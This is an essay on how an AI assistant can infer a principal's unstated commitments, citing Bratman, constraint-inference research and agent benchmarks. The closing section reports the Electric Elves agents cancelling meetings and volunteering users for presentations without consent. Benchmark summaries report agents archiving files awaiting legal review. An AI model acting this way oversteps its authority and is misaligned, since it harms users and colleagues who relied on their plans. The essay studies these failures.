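One sign that someone intends an outcome, according to Bratman, is that they look for ways to bring it about. A marathon runner who expects to wear down his sneakers doesn't look for ways to wear them down, but if he intends to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal test. On its first, simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent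 once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the floor would stay untouched with its owner at home, she might as well stay there, so she intends her hotel stay to keep people off the floor. The conference-goer would still want to attend even if her house were guaranteed to be empty without her going, so she doesn't intend her trip to empty the house. Ward and colleagues refine the definition for actions with several reasons, as when someone gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if she got only one of these. They distinguish this kind of intention from intentions for the future, so the test can identify a plan's purpose but not whether the principal has settled on the plan.

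On this argument, the side effects of the principal's own plans don't count as commitments that filter options, but a new option's side effects can still rule it out. A cheap late train is inadmissible if it would make the principal miss the dinner, even though missing the dinner would be only a side effect of taking the train. The expected side effects of existing plans can also matter as facts. The conference-goer will be away on Friday, so they can't accept a delivery that needs someone at home that day unless the cousin comes to stay.

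Bennett objects that intended means are too easy to redescribe. As McMahan reports the objection, Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead for long enough to make the government surrender, so perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths. *Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that his chosen way of making them seem dead is to kill them, but admits that this won't answer more sophisticated versions of the objection. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) still treats the difficulty, which it calls the "closeness problem", as unresolved. A narrow description can be useful to an assistant. If the first homeowner only needs the floor to be untouched, the cousin can sleep in a room with its own entrance. But an assistant might pick whichever description allows its preferred option, so it should use the one the principal would accept.

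In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the case leaves too much unsaid about the pilots' surroundings, their psychology and the structure of the thought experiment. Some other difference between the pilots' circumstances might therefore explain why terror bombing seems worse. The objection is aimed at the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen. Most of it doesn't affect the filter, which needs only the difference in how the pilots plan. But the complaint about psychology also applies to an assistant, because Bratman can stipulate his pilots' aims, while an assistant has to find out what its principal's aims are.

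Another proposal is that intentions are relative to alternatives. *Contrastive Intentions* opens with a billionaire who pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house with a family inside. The payment depends only on the gas. The paper notes that in such cases it can seem wrong to say that someone intends the side effect, yet acceptable to say that he intends it *rather than* something else. Whatever this shows about Ben, it is useful to ask what alternatives any commitment was chosen over. Someone who says she is going to Edinburgh on Friday may have chosen Friday over Thursday, or Edinburgh over staying at home, and she has settled the day only in the first case.

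### What a budget fixes

Suppose a principal's spreadsheet has the line "holiday: £600", and the assistant is considering a £700 cottage and a £150 concert ticket. If the line is a ceiling on holiday spending, it rules out the cottage but doesn't affect the concert. If it is an earmark, she has set aside that £600 for the holiday, so the concert ticket must be paid for with other money, and the cottage is possible if the extra £100 comes from elsewhere. If it is a forecast of the holiday's cost, it rules out neither, though the assistant should mention that the cottage costs more than she expected.

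The tests separate these readings fairly well. She would need a reason to exceed a ceiling, but would simply correct a forecast that turned out wrong. Evidence of an earmark is often a further step she takes, such as moving the money to a separate account or telling her partner what it is for. Her ceiling and her forecast can differ, for the same reason that Bratman can plan to stop at the bookshop while doubting that he will. She may be determined to spend at most £400 a month on restaurants and still expect to spend £450. An assistant that learned her budget by averaging her past spending would mistake £450 for her ceiling.

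### What a calendar entry records

A calendar entry for dinner with a sister who has accepted the invitation records a promise. An entry like "Hold: Berlin?" is a placeholder that keeps a slot free while the principal decides. She can reasonably have two placeholders for the same afternoon, just as she can apply for two jobs. But if she has told a client that she will keep the afternoon open until Wednesday, that is a promise, and the assistant can't book another meeting in that slot before then.

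The calendar entry "Pay rent, 9.00" is a reminder. The hour is only when the alert goes off, so a meeting at nine is no problem. The principal's commitment is to pay the rent that day, which would exclude a plan that left her without internet access from morning to midnight. Other entries, such as a partner's dentist appointment or a public holiday, record no commitment of hers. An empty guest list doesn't show that the time is free, because some blocks with no guests, such as a weekly run, may be policies that she would be annoyed to lose.

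### What a loyalty rules out

Suppose the principal's brother runs a catering firm and she asks the assistant to find a caterer for a party. If her loyalty to him means exclusivity, the assistant should consider only his firm. If it means priority, the assistant should not book anyone else until he has answered, but if he declines, it can consider any other firm. If she only favours him when the quotes are close, her loyalty is a reason to choose his firm but doesn't rule out the others.

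Her loyalty may also mean only that she won't act against him. His competitors are then acceptable, but the assistant shouldn't pass his confidential quote to one of them to get a lower price. She can foresee that he will lose the job if she hires a competitor. Whether that counts as acting against him depends on what she has settled, and the assistant shouldn't assume that it doesn't count just because his loss is a side effect and not her aim. Commercial "loyalty" is usually weaker than any of these. A member of an airline's frequent-flyer scheme has a reason to prefer that airline, but it would be odd to apologise for flying with another.

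### The kinds side by side

| Kind | Test | Effect on options | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off intention | She treats the question as closed and is working out how to do it | Excludes what clashes | Reading doubt about success as lack of commitment |
| Personal policy | She would need a reason to make an exception | Excludes, within its scope | Applying it to cases it was never meant for |
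| Promise | Someone relies on her word; breaking it calls for an apology | Excludes | Assuming that her change of mind ends it |
| Value or preference | She takes it into account but can go against it freely | Adds weight | Turning "prefers trains" into "won't fly" |
| Habit | A pattern with no decision behind it | Adds weight or breaks ties; excludes if she would be ashamed to depart from it | Treating frequency as a rule |
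| Wish | She has taken no steps and set no time | Adds a little weight | Planning towards it unasked |
| Goal pursued alongside a rival goal | She is trying for each and has accepted neither | Excludes what would spoil the attempt | Flagging the two goals as a conflict |
| Side effect of her own plan | She would do nothing to bring it about | Excludes nothing by itself | Protecting it as if she wanted it |
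| Authority limit | It binds the assistant and not her | The assistant may propose but not act | Treating everything under the limit as acceptable |
| Budget as ceiling | She would need a reason to exceed it | Excludes what goes over | Taking average spending for the ceiling |
| Budget as earmark | She has set money aside for a purpose | Excludes other uses of that money | Treating it as spare cash |
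| Budget as forecast | She would simply correct the figure | Excludes nothing | Refusing a purchase that exceeds it |
| Calendar placeholder | She has not confirmed it | Adds weight; excludes if she promised to keep the time free | Treating an overlap as an error |
| Calendar reminder | The time is only that of the alert | Excludes what would prevent the task | Blocking the hour |
| Loyalty as exclusivity | Using anyone else would need a reason | Excludes all rivals | Inferring it from repeat purchases |
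| Loyalty as priority | The person expects to be asked first | Excludes rivals until then | Never considering rivals |
| Loyalty as not acting against someone | She would owe an apology for harming them | Excludes acts against them | Excluding all dealings with their competitors |

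## Finding commitments the principal has not stated

The woman who asked for a Friday train to Edinburgh did not mention the dinner with her sister, the conference talk or her decision to stop flying, probably because they seemed too obvious. Her assistant can look for such commitments in four places. Explicit records, such as a calendar or a standing instruction, are the most reliable because they require the least guessing. The assistant has to guess more from her current circumstances, more again from her past choices, and most from what people in her position usually owe to others. A message accepting the dinner needs hardly any interpretation, but five declined invitations could mean several different things.

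### Explicit records

A standing instruction such as "never book me a flight" is the best evidence of a commitment, because the principal gave it to the assistant to act on. A message accepting an invitation is nearly as good, since it records her promise and shows who relies on it. Bookings show which plans she has spent money on, and a bank statement may show that she moves £200 into savings every payday. Such records are good evidence of dates, amounts and the other people involved, but poor evidence of how firm a plan is or what it is for, and they leave out commitments she has not written down.

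An empty slot in her calendar is therefore weak evidence that she is free, and how weak depends on how consistently she enters her plans. Suppose she has plans on one Friday evening in ten and enters 60% of them. If a Friday is blank, the probability that she has plans falls only from 10% to about 4%. If she enters 95% of her plans, it falls to about half a percent. The assistant can estimate the share she enters by checking how many past dinners in her messages or card payments were also in her calendar.

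An assistant can also miss a commitment that is in the records because its search tool returns too little. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave AI agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight when two reservations matched the name. When the search returned only the first match, the 36 earlier models they tested went ahead in 79% of runs, about as often as when only one reservation existed. Those models went ahead in 54% of runs when the search returned one match and a count of two, and in 20% when it listed both matches. Three of the newest models, tested separately (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), never went ahead when the search returned the count or listed both matches, but did so in at least 93% of runs when nothing indicated a second match.

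Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that last case. If every lookup available to an agent returns the same result whether there is one record or two, the agent will act before asking equally often in both cases. A calendar tool that returns only Friday's first event would create the same problem, because it could return a dentist appointment at 9 a.m. and omit the dinner at 7 p.m.

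A principal's remarks can prompt a useful check even when they are wrong. In another of the experiments, a user asked an agent to remove something, such as a folder, whose record showed one item inside. Among the 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the folder really was empty, the agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user said it was empty. Likewise, an assistant whose principal says "I'm free on Friday" has a specific claim to check against her calendar.

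### The present state of things

People's commitments also show in how they keep their money and belongings. Suppose the woman has £2,000 in a savings account and has left it there for six months while paying interest on a credit card. She has probably set that money aside for something, even if she has never written down what.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned this idea into a learning method. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she was avoiding it.

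1. Describe the room as a set of possible states, say what each action does, and choose the features Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases. A set of weights θ says how much she cares about each feature.
2. Assume that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually chose actions that served her preferences.
3. For a given θ, list every course of action τ that could have produced the state s₀ that the robot now sees, and add up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).
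4. Adjust θ until this sum is as large as possible. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have walked through this one, so an intact vase favours weights that penalise breaking it.
5. Add the inferred weights to those for the task Alice requested, θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_task, where λ sets how much the task counts, and plan with the total.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with three simpler robots in small simulated rooms. One only followed its instructions, another avoided changing anything, and a third avoided making any state unreachable. In one room, a toy train needed new batteries, and Alice had already used one of two. When the instructions mentioned only the door, the two cautious robots let the train stop because they treated using up the other battery as damage. The learning robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and replaced the battery.

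The learning robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a reason to go near it, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence of her wishes. An assistant could make the same mistake, because it can do things its principal never had occasion to do. If she has never had a reason to email all 900 of her contacts at once, the fact that she hasn't done so is no evidence that she would mind. The robot did avoid the distant vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she would have passed the vase.

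The results also depend on T, the length of time the robot assumes Alice has been there. When the robot overestimated T, it still learned what to avoid, because an unbroken vase is stronger evidence that she protected it if she has been there longer. But it got worse at learning what she wanted done. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has had a few minutes to pick them, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had all day. For an assistant that only has to avoid obstructing a principal's plans, overestimating T is safer than underestimating it.

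The state of things also reflects inertia and luck. Someone who has paid for a gym membership for a year without using it may only have forgotten to cancel it. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so their method would not infer that people want it. The method also gives preferences weights instead of ruling actions out, so a robot would still break the vase if its task were important enough. Shah and colleagues suggest that when inferred preferences conflict with a request, it might be better to tell Alice and ask her than to add the two together.

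The method also requires a complete model of how the room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced this with learned models that let a program simulate human actions backwards in time. The program could then reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. But that snapshot came from a simulated agent performing the skill optimally, so it was much cleaner evidence than a person's bank account or inbox.

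### Past choices

Suppose the calendar has no entries for Friday evenings, but the woman's messages show that she keeps declining Friday invitations. The assistant could start with a prior probability of 0.1 that she has committed her Friday evenings to something. Suppose also that a committed person declines a given invitation with probability 0.95, and an uncommitted person with probability 0.5. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of a commitment by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After n refusals, the probability is

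P = (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ)

which is about 0.43 after three refusals and 0.73 after five. Even five refusals in a row therefore leave a probability of more than one in four that her Fridays are free. An acceptance counts for much more, because a committed person accepts with probability 0.05 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.5, so it divides the odds by ten. One accepted invitation after the five refusals brings the probability down to about 0.22.

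The calculation treats the refusals as independent, but they often aren't. For example, five refusals to the same tedious colleague should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Telling a commitment from a taste

The bigger problem is that the calculation considers only two explanations. The woman may just dislike going out on Fridays, in which case she would also decline about 95% of invitations. Suppose the assistant assigns prior probabilities of 0.1 to a commitment, 0.1 to this dislike, and 0.8 to neither. After five refusals, the commitment and the dislike each have a probability of about 0.43, and after a hundred, almost exactly 0.5. Further refusals rule out her having no particular reason, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour.

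Refusing something she wants can help distinguish a commitment from a taste. Suppose a friend offers her a free ticket to a Friday performance of an opera she has wanted to see for years. She might refuse with probability 0.8 if she has a commitment, 0.2 if she merely likes quiet Fridays, and 0.05 if neither is true. If she refuses the ticket after the five ordinary refusals, the probability of a commitment rises to about 0.79 and that of a taste falls to about 0.20. The savings account is good evidence for the same reason, since she paid credit card interest rather than draw on it.

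She might also refuse the opera ticket because she very strongly dislikes going out, so that one refusal doesn't show that she has made a commitment. Her responses to several offers of different value are better evidence. If she refuses less often as the offers improve, she is probably weighing each offer against staying in. If she refuses the drinks, the opera and a well-paid evening's work, but goes out on the one Friday when her sister is abroad, she has probably promised her Fridays to her sister.

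### Learning constraints from what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general method for this kind of inference. It assumes that a person's rewards are known and infers the rules that explain what the person avoided, whereas most earlier methods for learning from behaviour infer the rewards that explain what the person did.

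1. Build a model of what someone could do without any special constraints, including where each action leads and how rewarding each complete course of action is.
2. Use it to predict behaviour. A person who is good but not perfect at pursuing rewards follows a course ξ with probability P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z, where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible courses.
3. For each candidate constraint, add up the predicted probability of all the courses it would forbid. Discard any candidate that forbids something the person actually did.
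4. Adopt the remaining candidate that forbids the most probability. It removes things the person was likely to do but never did, which makes the observed behaviour more probable.
5. Repeat with that constraint in place, and stop when another one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

Suppose a model based only on speed and price predicts that the woman will fly on 70% of her trips to Edinburgh, take the train on 28% and take the coach on 2%. She then takes the train four times in a row. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.28⁴, or about 0.6%. Adding the constraint "no coaches" raises it only to 0.7%. Under "no flights", 28 of every 30 remaining trips are by train, so the probability rises to 76%. The procedure therefore adds "no flights". Adding "no coaches" as well would bring an improvement below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the procedure stops.

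If she has also sworn off coaches, the method will miss it, because she was unlikely to take one anyway. Scobee and Sastry got the same result in a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. Their program found several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, a move nobody heading for the goal would have made. Missing such a constraint is harmless while the assistant behaves as the principal would, but becomes a problem if the assistant considers options she would never have looked at.

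The method can also infer constraints that don't exist. If a constraint could forbid any set of actions, the best explanation would always be a ban on everything the person hasn't done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping early. They prove that after i rounds the procedure covers at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would cover, which is 75% for two rounds and never less than about 63%. But with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding constraints, the procedure fitted the data closely while inferring many false constraints. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it detected the obstacle but also marked three clear squares of floor as forbidden.

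The assumption that the rewards are known causes the most trouble for assistants. If the woman rarely flies because she enjoys trains, and the model leaves out that enjoyment, the procedure will still conclude that she doesn't fly. The assistant would then mistake a preference for a policy and hide a flight she might have been glad to take. In the test with the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem by first learning people's ordinary rewards from walks across the empty floor. An assistant with earlier records could similarly study trips from before a suspected change, such as the year before she seems to have stopped flying.

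Their method also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the person never breaks the constraint in any demonstration. A principal who has given up meat but once ate a sausage at a wedding would appear to have no such policy.

### Later work on learning constraints

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) removes the assumption that actions have predictable results, and its algorithm also estimates how much risk the person tolerates. Distinguishing commitments from caution would help an assistant whose principal always takes an early train, since she may have promised to arrive by a certain time or may just dislike the risk of being late. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also extends Scobee and Sastry's formulation.

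*ILCL* (2025) presents a method for learning constraints that involve time, and tests whether they carry over to new, randomly generated environments. Many commitments involve time, such as finishing a report before going on holiday. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) studies how to learn what to avoid without examples of violations. An assistant is in a similar position, since it mostly sees a principal keeping her commitments.

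Passive methods may need many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that it will be informative. An assistant could similarly ask its principal a question that would reveal whether a commitment rules out the opera, but it shouldn't invite her just to see whether she refuses.

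*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) adds a partner's behavior as a source of evidence, which the invitation example left out. Its program inferred a robot's constraints by watching it work with a partner. With two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. With fixed arms, watching the partner as well as the robot roughly halved the error, because the partner's movements showed what it was adjusting to. Friends aren't physically linked as the robots were, but they also adjust to each other. If the woman's friends have all stopped suggesting Fridays, they may know of a commitment that isn't in her messages.

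Most of these methods come from robotics, where a demonstration is a path through space and a constraint is often an obstacle. The choices a principal makes in a week have many more reasons behind them, and an assistant will seldom have eight comparable examples of any one kind of choice.

### PTIME and learning from scheduling choices

Long before language models, researchers tried to build calendar assistants that learned from a person's choices. *A Personalized Time Management Assistant*, by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, describes PTIME, a scheduling program developed in the mid-2000s as part of a larger assistant project called CALO. One of its designers was Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on the 1988 architecture.

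PTIME learned in three ways: by watching the user's decisions, by seeking informative answers, and by taking direct advice. A learning program used this information to score each possible schedule on features such as the day of the week, the start time and how fragmented the day would be. In an example dialogue, Helen asks for a group meeting early next week, which clashes with her existing plans. PTIME offers several options, such as meeting without Bob, overlapping a seminar or moving her meeting with the boss. She replies that she doesn't mind overlapping some meetings and asks for more options like that. Her answer shows which of her constraints are flexible, and the designers were adding features so that PTIME could learn this flexibility from her choices.

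Scores of this kind suit preferences, but a score alone can't distinguish a meeting Helen is willing to move from one she promised to attend. PTIME was less limited by this because it handled both hard and soft constraints and read the user's to-do list as well as her calendar. A report due on Thursday has no calendar slot, but finishing it takes some uninterrupted hours before then, so PTIME's designers wanted the deadline to limit the time available for meetings. The assistant can derive this unstated commitment from an explicit record without learning from past behaviour.

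Learning from choices also goes wrong when circumstances change. Berry and colleagues note that users' scheduling preferences can change drastically, and planned a learner that would respond to sudden shifts. After someone has a baby, for example, five years of evening meetings may no longer be useful evidence of their preferences. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, sorts advice into authorisations (what the program may do), obligations (what it must do when something happens) and preferences (how it should rank actions). Both papers describe a design that was still being tested, so they don't show how well it learned.

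### What people in the same role usually owe

When the principal's records and behaviour reveal no commitments, an assistant can consider the commitments that people in her position usually have. Schoolteachers can seldom travel in term time, parents of small children usually have to collect them, and employees usually may not work for a competitor. The assistant can use these patterns to decide what to check, but a particular principal may be an exception, such as a teacher on sabbatical.

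Data about similar people should be used to set the prior. Suppose the woman shares custody of a son, and 30% of such parents keep Friday evenings for their children. Three refusals would then raise the probability of a commitment to about 0.75, compared with 0.43 when the prior was 0.1. Most of the difference comes from data about other parents, so if she is unusual, the assistant will be wrong about her every Friday until something corrects it.

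### Whether current agents look

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents discover requirements that users leave unsaid, using 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In 70, the agent had to infer a goal from the context. Another 56 involved irreversible harm, 46 involved privacy and 33 involved accessibility. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space but doesn't mention that active projects and files without backups should stay.

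The agent received the request and a description of a few apps and settings. It could then take up to 50 steps but could not ask the user anything. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone, following a written specification of what each action returned. Another model, GPT-5.2, checked the outcome against a list of criteria, and an agent passed a scenario only if it met all of them.

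| Model | Scenarios passed (%) | Average share of criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 49.4 |
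| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 37.8 |

The margin of error for the leading models is nearly 7 percentage points either way, so the scores of GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5 are not clearly different. Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored less than half as much as GPT-5. Extra thinking time added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

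The scores don't estimate how often these agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose difficult scenarios, keeping only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also admit that the unstated requirements reflect their own views of what users expect, which may not hold across cultures and age groups.

They examined 156 runs to see why agents failed. In each run, the agent met some criteria but not all, and could have discovered what it was missing. One of three recurring problems was that agents acted before investigating. In one scenario, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, although they could have learned from a single query that the lecture was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Eight models made this kind of mistake, in 73% of the scenarios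 that involved streaming to another device. In a scenario about archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check each file's review status and archived some that were awaiting legal review.

The other two problems were incomplete settings and changes that agents should have reversed. When a user wanted to share earphones with a colleague, 89% of agents switched the sound to mono so that each person would hear everything, but only 11% also centred the volume balance. When a request was clearly temporary, agents made no plan to restore the old settings in 64% of cases.

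Almost any user would want most of these requirements met, so the study is only indirect evidence about commitments peculiar to one principal. But an agent that doesn't check where the sound is playing is unlikely to check whether its principal has a dinner planned. All sixteen models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which followed up every counted record in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that newer models explore more readily when something signals that there is more to find, but a request for a train on Friday doesn't signal that the principal has a dinner.

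### Directed probing

An agent can first estimate how much the request leaves out, instead of waiting for a signal. *AURA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested this in a simulated town with five inhabitants. Anyone can see where the inhabitants are and what they are doing, but an agent has to use a tool to learn whether someone is busy, how they feel or what they want. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk.

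Before answering, AURA prompts a language model to list the needs that might lie behind the question and to score, from 0 to 1, the gap between those needs and the literal question. The score limits the number of lookups, and the model recommends which tools to use. For the question about Lin Wei, the gap is 0.6, which allows up to three lookups. AURA stops after the second, which shows that she is busy.

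Judges scored how well answers to 100 questions covered the hidden need. The whole system averaged 0.804, compared with 0.733 for an agent that chose its own lookups without the estimate and 0.223 for one that used no tools. When Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, the ceiling alone scored higher than the whole system, at 0.827. The recommended tools sometimes led the agent to a plausible but less useful lookup. The decision to probe was the useful part, and the gap score was a poor guide to how much probing would help. Questions with larger gaps benefited less, mainly because the ordinary agent already handled many of them well.

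Probing also reduced accuracy. Human raters who could see the true state of the town judged AURA's answers significantly less accurate than the ordinary agent's. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues conclude that more of what it said was unsupported by its lookups. An assistant that searches for commitments this way could report a dinner that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues suggest letting the agent assert only what a lookup returned.

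The judge was a language model, and in the main experiments it was the same model that ran the agent. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the hidden needs, and none of those needs were commitments. The study therefore supports a modest recommendation that, before acting on a short request, assistants do a few lookups to check what it might leave out, even if it looks complete.

### The privacy cost of searching

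The least reliable evidence is often the most intrusive to collect. An assistant can find a dinner in a calendar by looking at one evening, but to infer a commitment from declined invitations, it needs years of private messages, including some from friends who never agreed to let software read them. This is another reason to start with explicit records and stop when they settle the question.

Li and colleagues measured part of this problem on 30 questions designed so that an agent might use forbidden tools. An agent that called every tool on every question used a forbidden one each time. One that planned its lookups in advance did so in 78.9% of cases, and one that chose them as it went along did so in 25.6%. AURA never did, and its answers were about as accurate as those of the two selective agents. But AURA avoided the forbidden tools because it allowed no lookups for simple factual questions,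 not because it recognised which information was private. It would allow many lookups for a request that might conflict with an unstated commitment, so this protection wouldn't apply.

Tools can limit what a search reveals. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a test of retail agents. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers fixed this with a lookup that asks for the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Task completion stayed close to normal for customers who knew their street. A calendar tool could similarly show whether Friday evening is free without listing what is on it. That is enough for booking a train, although the assistant would not know whether a blocked evening was a promise or a reminder.

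An assistant can also reveal a commitment by acting on it. Berry and colleagues observe that people may not want to share their schedules, and may want to turn down a meeting without saying they did so deliberately. If an assistant declines every Friday invitation for its principal, the sender can make the same calculation as before and reach 0.73 after five refusals, even if the assistant never gives a reason.

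Loyalties are the hardest case. People seldom write them down, so an assistant has to infer them from whom the principal writes to, where she gives money and which groups she belongs to. For example, an assistant that inferred from a principal's donations that she is Jewish could sharply raise its estimate that her Friday evenings are taken, because the Sabbath begins then, and it would often be right. But she may not have wanted it to infer her religion, and if the inference is wrong, it has classified her by religion for no benefit.

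To book a train, the assistant needs to know only that the principal's Fridays are taken. Knowing why would help in unusual cases, such as when a train arrives just after sunset, but the assistant could ask her then. Her loyalties to people and firms usually matter only when a request makes her choose between them, such as when she needs a caterer and her brother runs a catering firm. Even then, the assistant can check whether any caterer on its shortlist is in her contacts, which reveals far less than reading her family's messages to work out whom she favours.

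## Acting, excluding or asking when a commitment is uncertain

An assistant will often be unsure whether a commitment exists, even after a careful search. Suppose it has found a cheap train that reaches Edinburgh at 8.40 on Friday evening. The principal's calendar is blank, but an unfinished exchange of messages suggests she may have promised her sister dinner at seven. The assistant can book the train, exclude it or ask the principal.

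### The rule

The assistant can choose whichever has the smallest expected loss: acting, excluding the option or asking. Let p be the probability, estimated from its search, that the option breaches a commitment. Let B be the loss if it does, L the loss from excluding an option that breaches no commitment, and q the loss from asking. The expected loss is pB for acting, (1 − p)L for excluding the option, and q for asking.

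Suppose B is 400 and L is 60, in units worth roughly a pound each. A question normally costs 5, but costs 100 if the assistant has to wake her.

| Situation | p | Act | Exclude | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner is plausible, she is awake | 0.2 | 80 | 48 | 5 | Ask |
| Dinner is very unlikely, she is awake | 0.01 | 4 | 59.4 | 5 | Act |
| Dinner is plausible, she is asleep | 0.2 | 80 | 48 | 100 | Exclude |

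Acting beats asking when p is below q/B, which is 1.25% here. Excluding beats asking when p is above 1 − q/L, or about 92%. If the assistant can't ask, it should act when p is below L/(B + L), or about 13%, and exclude otherwise. Asking is never the best choice when q is more than BL/(B + L), or about 52, so waking her is never worthwhile at these stakes.

Asking is the best option over such a wide range that the assistant needs only rough numbers. At p = 0.2, it should ask her whenever B is above 25 and L is above 6.25. This makes the rule more practical than fully weighing the dinner against the fare.

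*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, applies similar reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling program from the late 1990s that had to choose whether to act when the user's goal was uncertain. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the expected utility of acting as p·u(act, goal) + (1 − p)·u(act, no goal), where p is the probability that the user has a particular goal. The program compares this with the same sum for doing nothing and picks the option with the higher value.

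The rule is meant to handle doubt about whether a commitment exists, not to weigh a known commitment against the merits of a train. When p is 1, excluding the train loses nothing, so the assistant excludes it however cheap it is, as Bratman's filter requires. When p is slightly below 1, though, the rule can give the wrong answer. If p is 0.9, the assistant can't reach the principal, and the train is a bargain worth 5,000, excluding it has an expected loss of 500 and acting only 360. The assistant would then book a train that conflicts with a dinner that almost certainly exists. It is better to treat so probable a commitment as known, and to wait until the principal can answer before proposing to break it.

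### What the rule leaves out

The assistant's estimate of p may be wrong. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that she has plans on a blank Friday at 0.5%, but her calendar is incomplete and the chance is really 4.3%. It expects to lose 2 by acting, while the true expected loss is about 17. The loss from asking is 5 in either case. An assistant that has reason to distrust its estimates should therefore ask even when p seems a little below the threshold.

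Expected-loss calculations also treat a 1% chance of losing 400 the same as a certain loss of 4. That is reasonable for a missed dinner, since the principal can apologise and arrange another, and such small losses average out over a year. It works poorly for deleting the only copy of her family photographs, because she can't get them back and the assistant probably hasn't put a sensible number on losing them. For losses like this, a fixed requirement to ask, like the confirmation step Yao proposes for irreversible actions, is safer than a calculation.

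B should also include other people's losses. If the sister would lose 200 from a missed dinner, on top of the principal's 400, B is 600 and the assistant should start asking at about 0.8% instead of 1.25%. The two losses still differ, because the principal can accept her own by saying yes to the train, but her sister hasn't agreed to hers.

### When the principal doesn't answer

The rule also assumes that questions will be answered in time. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute saw how much this matters when they ran a system called Electric Elves in their own office from June to December 2000. Each of about ten users had a software agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

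*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version failed. Each agent learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in the meeting room until they gave up. The designers then had the agent decide alone if the user did not answer within five minutes.

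While this version was running around the clock, one agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. After a time-out, the same agent volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. Another agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five-minute time limit ran out. An agent also delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, which was correct under its learned rule but maddening for everyone invited.

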